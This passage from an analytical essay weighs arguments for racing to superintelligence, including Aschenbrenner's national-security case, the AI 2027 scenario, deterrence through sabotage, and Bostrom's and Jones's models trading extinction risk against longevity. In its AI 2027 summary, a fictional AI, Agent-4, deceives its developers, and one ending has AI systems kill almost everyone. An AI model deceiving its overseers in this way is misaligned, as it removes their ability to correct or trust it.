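He expects a million times more research effort to make progress only ten times as fast, because the researchers would have to share the chips available for experiments. In the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, with λ at 0.75, the same increase in effort would make progress about 30,000 times as fast. To get a speed-up of only ten, λ would have to be about 0.17.

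The tenfold figure is still a judgement rather than a measurement. Colleagues at AI companies told Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers help so much, the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to the leading models. A lack of chips may partly explain this, but the automated researchers would be short of chips too.

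Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputes the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's early date for AGI, but Aschenbrenner's argument would still apply if AGI came later. A more serious gap in the argument is that faster AI research does not by itself produce new weapons. Aschenbrenner fills this gap with the premise of accelerated progress, in which billions of superintelligent systems would move into other fields, solve robotics and do a century's research within years.

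### From faster research to a military lead

*The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years would be roughly equivalent to a normal lead of 20 or 30.

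But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Such an attack would have to work almost perfectly. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a rival's 200 warheads, two would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13%. A cyberattack that disabled every missile at once would have better odds, but the attacker could not rehearse it and would risk losing its own cities if it failed.

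### Why companies might not keep the secret

A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and a spy who copies the file gets what the developer spent billions of dollars to make. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worries most that China might steal an automated researcher just before an intelligence explosion and start its own. Stolen algorithms could also help China catch up, since he expects the best American ones to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. In 2024, thousands of people at AI companies had access to important secrets. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI company, admitted to being at level 0 on a security scale where level 4 gives some chance of stopping the most capable states.

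A security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority. Only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. Researchers would need security clearances and constant monitoring, and they would work in sealed rooms. Data centres would need the protection of a military base and would be disconnected from outside networks.

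An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argues that companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state on their own. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories already, but adds that a national project would be hard to secure.

This is a good case for government help with security, but a weaker one for government control. Officials could vet staff, guard buildings and test defences at several private companies. Aschenbrenner himself blames competition for the companies' neglect of security, since no company wants to adopt strict measures alone if they slow its research by 10%. A rule binding all of them would solve that problem without a merger. Governments also lose secrets, and his own list of thefts by foreign spies and hackers includes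 22 million security-clearance files taken from the US government. If spies already work at the companies, they would move to a single site with everyone else unless the vetting caught them.

### Why the state might take over

Aschenbrenner has other reasons for wanting the state in charge. In *The Project*, he argues that nobody would let a chief executive command nuclear weapons, and that superintelligence would be at least as powerful. He also thinks competing companies will neglect safety, whereas a merged project could give up part of the country's lead to work on safety. He thinks regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation might change every week.

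He suggests that the AI companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. He does not expect the army to simply absorb them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, while Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Private companies would later develop civilian uses. Allied democracies would take part, and other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

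Aschenbrenner presents a government-led project mainly as a forecast, expecting some form of it by 2027 or 2028. He compares the change of mood he expects to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from ignoring COVID to spending more than a tenth of its GDP on the response. The forecast has some historical support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that private companies are developing powerful AI with very little government oversight, which was not true of nuclear weapons or space exploration.

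Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government-led AGI project could come true even if the project is unwise, and he admits that he is not confident the government would run it well. He argues that if a government takeover is inevitable, starting early is better than starting in a panic. This argument is reasonable only if the takeover is inevitable, because otherwise people who prepare for the project may cause it.

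His argument about command also has a flaw. He trusts American institutions with superintelligence partly because generals refuse illegal orders. But he warns in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would never have to fear a coup, and an American president with such soldiers would not depend on the generals either.

### The Commission's recommendation

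The idea reached Congress within months. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* as part of its annual report. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to prioritise those orders.

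The Commission reports that a 2017 Chinese plan aims to make the country a leader in AI by 2030, and that one estimate put state-led investment in semiconductors at over $150 billion in ten years. But it also finds that the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models. It cites an estimate that Chinese chipmakers are around five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.

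None of this shows that China was trying to build AGI. The Commission mentions AGI only where it recommends that America build it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report contains no evidence for that. China may have had plans that the Commission could not see. But China's wish to lead the AI industry is a weak reason for a wartime programme, especially if publicly announcing an American race to AGI might prompt China to start its own.

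The Commission also defines AGI inconsistently, both as AI that at least equals people in every cognitive field and as AI that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. It is unclear which would count as success. Although the Commission shares Aschenbrenner's analogy, the specific actions it lists for the programme include neither measures to prevent theft nor time set aside for safety, which he considers most urgent.

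### A race told month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents similar ideas through a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The story measures AI's effect on research with a "progress multiplier", the number of months the company's staff would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress they make in one month with it. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an excellent AI programmer, but the multiplier is only about 4 because experiments still take computing power. It reaches 10 by the middle of the year. A later system, Agent-4, raises it to about 50, so the company makes almost a year's progress each week.

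The multiplier does not apply to the supply of chips. If better algorithms account for half of normal AI progress and more computing power for the other half, a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress makes AI improve 5.5 times as fast overall.

In the story, China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models and stays a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to stop using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of China, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows development and gives OpenBrain much of the computing power of other American companies. OpenBrain's researchers make the AI safe, but the few people on the committee end up with enormous power.

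A story cannot show how likely any of this is, but this one makes Aschenbrenner's fear concrete, because the committee takes its worst risk when its lead is too short to give any of it up. In the second ending, the project succeeds and almost nobody can hold it to account, a problem that Aschenbrenner passes over.

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have changed more than once. Kokotajlo already thought 2028 more likely than 2027 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying around 2030. At the end of that year his group published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than the old one had. An important reason was that the group now expected less help from AI that automates only part of the research. In 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier again. These revisions affect how long governments would have to prepare, but a country a few months behind would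 have the same motive to race in 2032 as in 2027.

### Rivals who might not wait

Some writers accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage but conclude that a race for it would be a mistake. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would not let America win. A government project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. A rival that expected to lose everything could hack the training runs, sabotage the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

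They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz explains the hope that if states can detect and deter one another's attempts to build superintelligence, it might be held off until the world is ready for it. But he doubts that preparing cyberattacks on data centres would clearly do more good than harm.

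Aschenbrenner partly agrees with the three authors. He writes that countries would have a big incentive to disable an enemy's AI clusters before it gained a permanent lead. But he thinks America could protect its clusters through that period, while they think it should not count on doing so. Whether rivals could act in time depends largely on how long the intelligence explosion takes. They would have time to notice one that lasted several years, but one that took three months inside existing data centres might be over before they understood what had happened.

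The two plans also conflict over secrecy. Deterrence requires each side to see some of the other's work, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to seal off the American project. If he succeeded, rivals could no longer secretly corrupt a training run, but they could still attack the project with missiles.

### Whether holding back could pay

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, a race would invite war, and haste would make people more likely to lose control of the AI. A government that won would hold so much power that its own democracy might not survive. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing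 whatever the others do.

Whether a government should race can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a government values winning the race at 100, an agreement that both sides keep at 80, and either defeat or an AI catastrophe at 0. If it races alone, it runs a 30% risk of catastrophe and otherwise wins, so racing is worth 70. If both sides race, the risk rises to 50% and each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so racing is worth 25. A government that is certain its rival will hold back should therefore do the same, since 80 is better than 70. But if it is certain that its rival will race, it should race too, since 25 is better than the 0 it would get by holding back.

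With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will too. If the risks were 60% when one side races alone and 80% when both race, being 20% sure would be enough. If the risk of racing alone were below 20%, a government would do better to race whatever its rival did. So someone who thinks superintelligence will be fairly easy to control has reason to reject Katzke and Futerman's conclusion, even if they share all the pair's beliefs about military power.

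Aschenbrenner thinks neither side could ever be sure enough that the other was complying with an AI agreement. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s were stable because both sides kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. If no one had nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a few would gain a great deal, and he believes a secret AI project would be equally tempting. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation and never adequately considers a pause. His point about cheating is sound, but it supports inspection as much as racing. A project that needs huge data centres is easier to inspect than one that needs only a clever algorithm.

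### One project or several

In a December 2024 Forethought analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the step from government involvement to a single project. They tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

They found no clear answer on the other two main considerations, race dynamics and security. A merger would end the race among Western companies but might alarm China into racing harder. A single project would have fewer people to monitor and more money for security, but it would also be a more tempting target, and governments could help secure several companies without merging them.

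The effect on power seemed clearer, because a single project removes a check that exists while several companies have similar AI. Each company has some ability to expose or resist another that tries to seize control, and a government cannot easily make all of them serve one person.

Aschenbrenner could answer that having several companies also means having several chief executives who might attempt a coup. If each of five companies had an independent 2% chance of producing such an attempt, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. But an attempt is more likely to succeed when nobody else has comparable AI. Aschenbrenner also compares AGI with nuclear weapons, which society does not control by giving companies their own arsenals. The comparison is less apt than it seems, because a warhead cannot help its owner replace the officials who are supposed to supervise it.

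### What a lead of months is worth

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires a lead of about two years. The table shows how much advantage shorter leads would give if military technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, a country needed three years to replace its weapons, and its rival started replacing its own as soon as it caught up.

| Lead in superintelligence | Equivalent lead at the usual pace | Share of weapons replaced before the rival starts | Lead left after a six-month safety delay |
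|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | 6% | None |
| 6 months | 5 years | 17% | None |
| 1 year | 10 years | 33% | 6 months |
| 2 years | 20 years | 67% | 18 months |

A two-month lead would give a country better designs but hardly any new weapons, unless its factories were very fast. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time and then shut down enemy forces by hacking. This version of the argument requires an intelligence explosion within months and enemy forces that software alone can disable, rather than a century of scientific progress. It is doubtful that software alone could disable the forces of a nuclear state that sees the danger coming and disconnects its most important systems.

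The argument for better security still holds if the lead is short, because a country that is only just ahead would be hurt most by the theft of its work. But a short lead weakens the argument that winning the race would bring safety. Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and that winning such a race might bring the world to the brink of destruction.

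A government project would therefore have to lengthen the lead. It might do so by pooling the companies' chips and stopping some theft, but it could also shorten the lead by provoking China into a larger effort or by taking a year to reorganise laboratories that were working well. Nobody has good estimates of these effects. The chip restrictions that Amodei recommends could also lengthen the lead, without a merger.

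### Policy in December 2026

The US government has adopted some of the language of a race but not Aschenbrenner's plan. There is no public sign of a government-run project to build AGI.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This makes official statements easy to misread. The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win, but the term now covers all AI, including existing systems.

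The administration announced a voluntary accord with the industry on the same day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies remain separate and keep control of their own models.

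The security agencies have gained a larger role, as Aschenbrenner predicted. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Aschenbrenner's forecast of a full government project by 2027 or 2028 could still come true.

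The largest government programme in this area is the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July. The mission is a bet that AI can speed up science, so it officially endorses a mild form of the acceleration premise. But it is meant to use AI in research, not to build AGI, and its funding is less than 1% of the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend.

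A secret AGI project is possible. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But an AGI project on the scale he describes would need data centres and power supplies that would be hard to hide.

The United States and China have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in September. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. These steps fall far short of inspecting each other's data centres, which a treaty against racing would probably require. An incident channel could still be useful if each country comes to fear sabotage, because a government whose AI system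 has failed could ask whether the other side was responsible before retaliating.

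## The case that delaying AI costs lives

The national-security argument for speed applies only if a rival might win, but another argument would hold even if only one country could build AI. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If AI could soon cure both, every delay would mean that some people die who could have lived. Delay would also deprive people of the technology's other benefits in the meantime.

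### From "Astronomical Waste" to "a form of murder"

Nick Bostrom, who is better known for warning about superintelligence, gave the most detailed version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculates what humanity loses by settling the stars late. Our supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

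Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict, even though delay loses potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of delay would lose almost none of the possible future lives, while extinction would lose all of them. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses as many lives on average as delaying by ten million years.

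A less famous part of the paper considers the person-affecting view, a moral view that counts only effects on particular people, here those already alive. On this view, it is not enough for humanity to reach the stars eventually, because people alive today need technology to arrive before they die. Bostrom therefore thought that someone with this view should weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He returned to that comparison in 2026.

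The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder", Fortune (2023) reported. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his reason, that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

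The word "any" goes too far, since slowing down an AI system that was about to help someone release a plague would save lives. "Murder" is also the wrong word. Forcibly keeping a surgeon from a dying patient comes close to killing the patient, but a pause in AI development would postpone research that might lead to a cure, and its purpose would be to prevent other deaths. The pause would increase deaths overall only if it caused more than it prevented.

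### An operation on everyone alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without surgery. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which opponents of superintelligence often use. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

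His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death risk of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 each year, for as long as they live. Their life expectancy would then be 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

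(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after the launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold for acceptable risk would be 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%. By this measure, even fairly ordinary medical progress would justify a very large risk.

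The 97% figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as this year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the middle rate in Bostrom's later models, the threshold falls to 44%. With the same discount, it is 72% if life after the launch is twice as good. Bostrom acknowledges that people may care less about additional years once they have many, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

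He has told readers that the 97% figure marks only the point where life expectancy stops rising, and does not mean such a risk is acceptable. He adopts the person-affecting view for the analysis without endorsing it overall, and suggests it could be one part of a more plausible view. The paper also states that its results do not by themselves support any policy.

### How long to wait

Real decision-makers could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year. If r is that rate of decline, compounded continuously, launching after t years gives a life expectancy of

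E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they then gain. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or at once if the risk is already lower. The table gives the best waiting times according to this formula.

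| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| *Risk at which waiting stops helping* | *69%* | *32%* | *19%* | *3%* |

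Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough.

In the last row, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the model is after about nine years, even though there would still be a 32% chance that everyone dies. Waiting 40 years would reduce the risk to 6%, but by then 63% of the people now alive would have died of other causes, so average life expectancy would be about 507 years instead of 774.

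Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before AGI exists from the time after. Researchers can test the actual system only once it exists, so he expects safety work to go very fast for the first weeks or months after that, fairly fast for about another year, and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

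The second half of that advice would be much harder to follow than the first. Companies already want to reach AGI quickly. To pause there, they would have to hold back an extremely valuable product while their rivals caught up, and Bostrom puts the leader's current advantage at a few months. He suggests that the leader could use that time for safety work and that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily. If neither happened, companies would rush to AGI and skip the pause that was supposed to make it safe.

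He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ended. Most of these dangers depend on how governments design a pause, and they seem smaller for a short pause close to AGI than for an open-ended ban.

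### How soon the cures would have to come

These formulas assume that the death rate falls on the day of the launch. Real treatments would take longer, and even Amodei allows 5 to 10 years for them. The next table keeps Bostrom's constant yearly death risk but adds a lag between a successful launch and the cures.

| Lag before the cures | People now alive who live to see them | Life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Highest risk worth taking |
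|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 10 years | 78% | 1,099 years | 96% |
| 30 years | 47% | 682 years | 94% |
| 100 years | 8% | 152 years | 74% |

Rapid medical progress seems to matter little in this model, mostly because the model ignores ageing. If the risk of death stayed constant, 8% of people now alive would survive another hundred years, and their extra centuries account for most of the 152-year average. In reality, almost nobody would live another hundred years without the cures.

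Suppose instead that everyone had exactly 40 years left. A lag of 30 years would then not change the threshold, because everyone would live to see the cures, but a lag of more than 40 years would remove the benefit. Real people fall between these two cases. Cures that took 30 years would arrive in time for most of today's young adults but too late for most people now over 70.

The argument therefore depends on a cure for ageing arriving within the lifetimes of people now alive, a weaker condition than a century of progress in a decade. If ordinary research would take a hundred years to find a cure, a tenfold speed-up would bring it in ten years and a threefold speed-up in about 33. Either would save many people. But the speed-up has to happen in medicine, not only in MacAskill and Moorhouse's average across all fields.

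The cures might also come from AI that is less capable and less dangerous than superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would change his answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Those 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as nine and a half years do now. But he doubts that death rates will fall much before AGI, because new medicines must pass long trials and then reach billions of people. He also fears that near-AGI systems could raise death rates by spreading weapons or provoking wars.

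When readers pressed him, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, and saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence could help. But he never estimates how likely such progress is, though it could change the result more than many of the details he models carefully. He also treats trials unevenly, since they slow medicine down before the launch but his formulas let death rates fall immediately after it.

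Anyone who expects AI to compress a century of progress in biology into a much shorter period faces a similar problem. If AI systems working as researchers under human control could cure most diseases, people could have those cures without deploying superintelligence throughout society. The case for haste is strongest if only superintelligence can cure ageing and can do it quickly.

### What a year's pause would cost

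Bostrom assumes a constant 1 in 40 risk of dying each year, which would mean that 2.5% of people die annually. The real figure is about 0.76% of the world's population, based on his count of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths happen in old age, so fewer people die in the next few years than a constant risk implies.

This matters for a short pause. Let d be the share of people who die during a year's pause, p the chance that launching now would kill everyone, and p′ the chance after the pause. Assume, generously to the case for speed, that a successful launch would prevent all deaths immediately. Launching now saves a share 1 − p of people on average, while launching a year later saves (1 − d) × (1 − p′). The two are equal when

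p − p′ = (1 − p) × d/(1 − d)

| Risk if launched now | Risk after a year at which the pause breaks even, using actual deaths | The same, using a yearly death risk of 1 in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | Impossible |
| 10% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 48.7% |

If the risk is 10%, a year's pause has to lower it by about 0.7 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it causes. A pause that lowered it to 9% would save lives on average, even if we ignore future generations. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a pause of that length would easily prevent more deaths than it caused. But if the risk is below 0.76%, a year's pause causes more deaths than it prevents, even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

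Using actual deaths also lengthens the best wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's death rate is about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. Under a constant rate of 0.76%, it is about 20 years, by which time the risk is 6%. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between the two.

The daily death toll can also mislead people about whom a delay would harm. If cures take ten years to develop after a launch, nobody who dies today could have been saved by launching today. A year's delay would harm the people who die in the eleventh year from now. Roughly as many people would die that year as die in a year now, but ordinary medicine would have ten years to improve and might save some of them.

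### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculations leave out everyone who has not been born. Häggström argues that Bostrom is responsible for his choice of which question to study first, especially since he postponed the analysis of future generations to a time that may never come if superintelligence goes wrong. Häggström also worries that readers will take the results as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can always say that they merely follow from an assumption.

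Bostrom has conceded that people will probably quote him that way. He says the person-affecting view is worth studying because governments come closer to it than to treating all possible future people equally. They spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. This is true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Governments that plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries evidently care about the people who will be alive then.

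Even a little concern for future people changes the result a good deal. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people now alive who were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. *Astronomical Waste* treats each percentage point of extinction risk avoided as worth millions of years of delay, so on its view they should wait for as long as waiting makes extinction less likely. The two papers have the same author but give nearly opposite advice, mainly because they count different people.

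The person-affecting calculation also treats a 32% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 32% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of extinction could instead stand for the expected share of people killed. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, but unlike extinction, that plan would at least leave survivors who could have children and carry on.

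In reply to this comparison, he said that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. That distinction is reasonable, but it also counts against Andreessen's argument. If letting something happen differs from killing, a government that slows AI down is not murdering the people who die of disease in the meantime.

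### Who would have to agree

A heart patient chooses whether to have an operation and risks only their own life, whereas superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once, including people who feel well and people who refuse. Häggström finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find it mad to be asked.

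Bostrom replied that the patient in the surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform it. He added that the real decision will probably not follow an ideal or fully legitimate process, so it is useful to ask how people might improve it at the margin. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not justify launching AI without asking people first.

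Agreement would be hard to reach because people have different amounts to lose. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. By his timing formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with about five years left to live gains from launching as soon as the risk is below 65%, while someone with about 70 years left should wait until it is 11%.

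Even that understates the conflict. His 1,400-year figure comes from the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, so those in rich countries already have the low yearly risk of death that superintelligence is supposed to provide. They would gain almost no lifespan from a launch this year instead of next, yet they would lose the most if the launch went wrong.

Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off would usually favour launching AI earlier, since the sick and the old cannot wait for better odds. He rejects the idea that life after about 70 adds little value, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

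The study shows that very old people want to go on living, as he says. It also suggests that they are reluctant to give up time, even for a much better life. They might not accept a 65% chance of immediate death, although the AI gamble would offer them more years as well as better ones.

People also care about their families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That may be true among people now alive, but it leaves out many people's hope that their families will continue for generations to come.

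### Weighing growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones, who argues that weak links will slow AI's economic effects, has compared the benefits of rapid growth with the risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he starts with people's incomes instead of their lifespans. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long to keep using it.

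Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value is about six. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the risk of extinction multiplied by this value is less than the extra growth. With a 1% risk and 10% growth, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

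As people grow richer, they reach a point where more consumption no longer justifies the risk of using AI. How soon they reach it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (log utility), people should use AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that wellbeing has an upper limit, they might stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should not start in either case.

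His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI, and it lets AI reduce deaths. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, and γ = 1 corresponds to log utility.

| γ | Highest risk worth taking for 10% growth | For infinite consumption at once | For 10% growth and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
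| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value, is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, is worth a risk of more than one in four. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra wealth does.

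This makes Jones's result much closer to Bostrom's than it first appears. With the discount rate Jones uses, a net 1% a year, halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of 25%. The same discount rate would reduce Bostrom's 97% to 69%. Most of the remaining difference arises because Jones assumes that life expectancy doubles, while Bostrom assumes that it rises 35-fold. Both results depend on medical advances, so someone who expects AI to bring wealth but few cures should accept a risk of only a few per cent.

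In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI, depending on what benefits AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of his examples, because all later generations live longer too. This second result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could wait, make AI safer and then enjoy the same long lives, later generations would gain very little from taking the risk now.

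Jones himself says that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. After he corrected an error in his code, some cases that had not seemed to favour pausing turned out to favour it.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. He points out that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the COVID pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP each year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if only people now alive count. The exceptions are mainly scenarios where the risk is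 low and the spending does little to reduce it.

Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes in general, without any appeal to the distant future. So the person-affecting view can favour both a faster launch and a large safety budget. In Bostrom's model, people who want the cures soon have a particular reason to pay for safety research now, because it can reduce the risk without delaying the cures.

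## The view that AI-risk writers repeat industry hype

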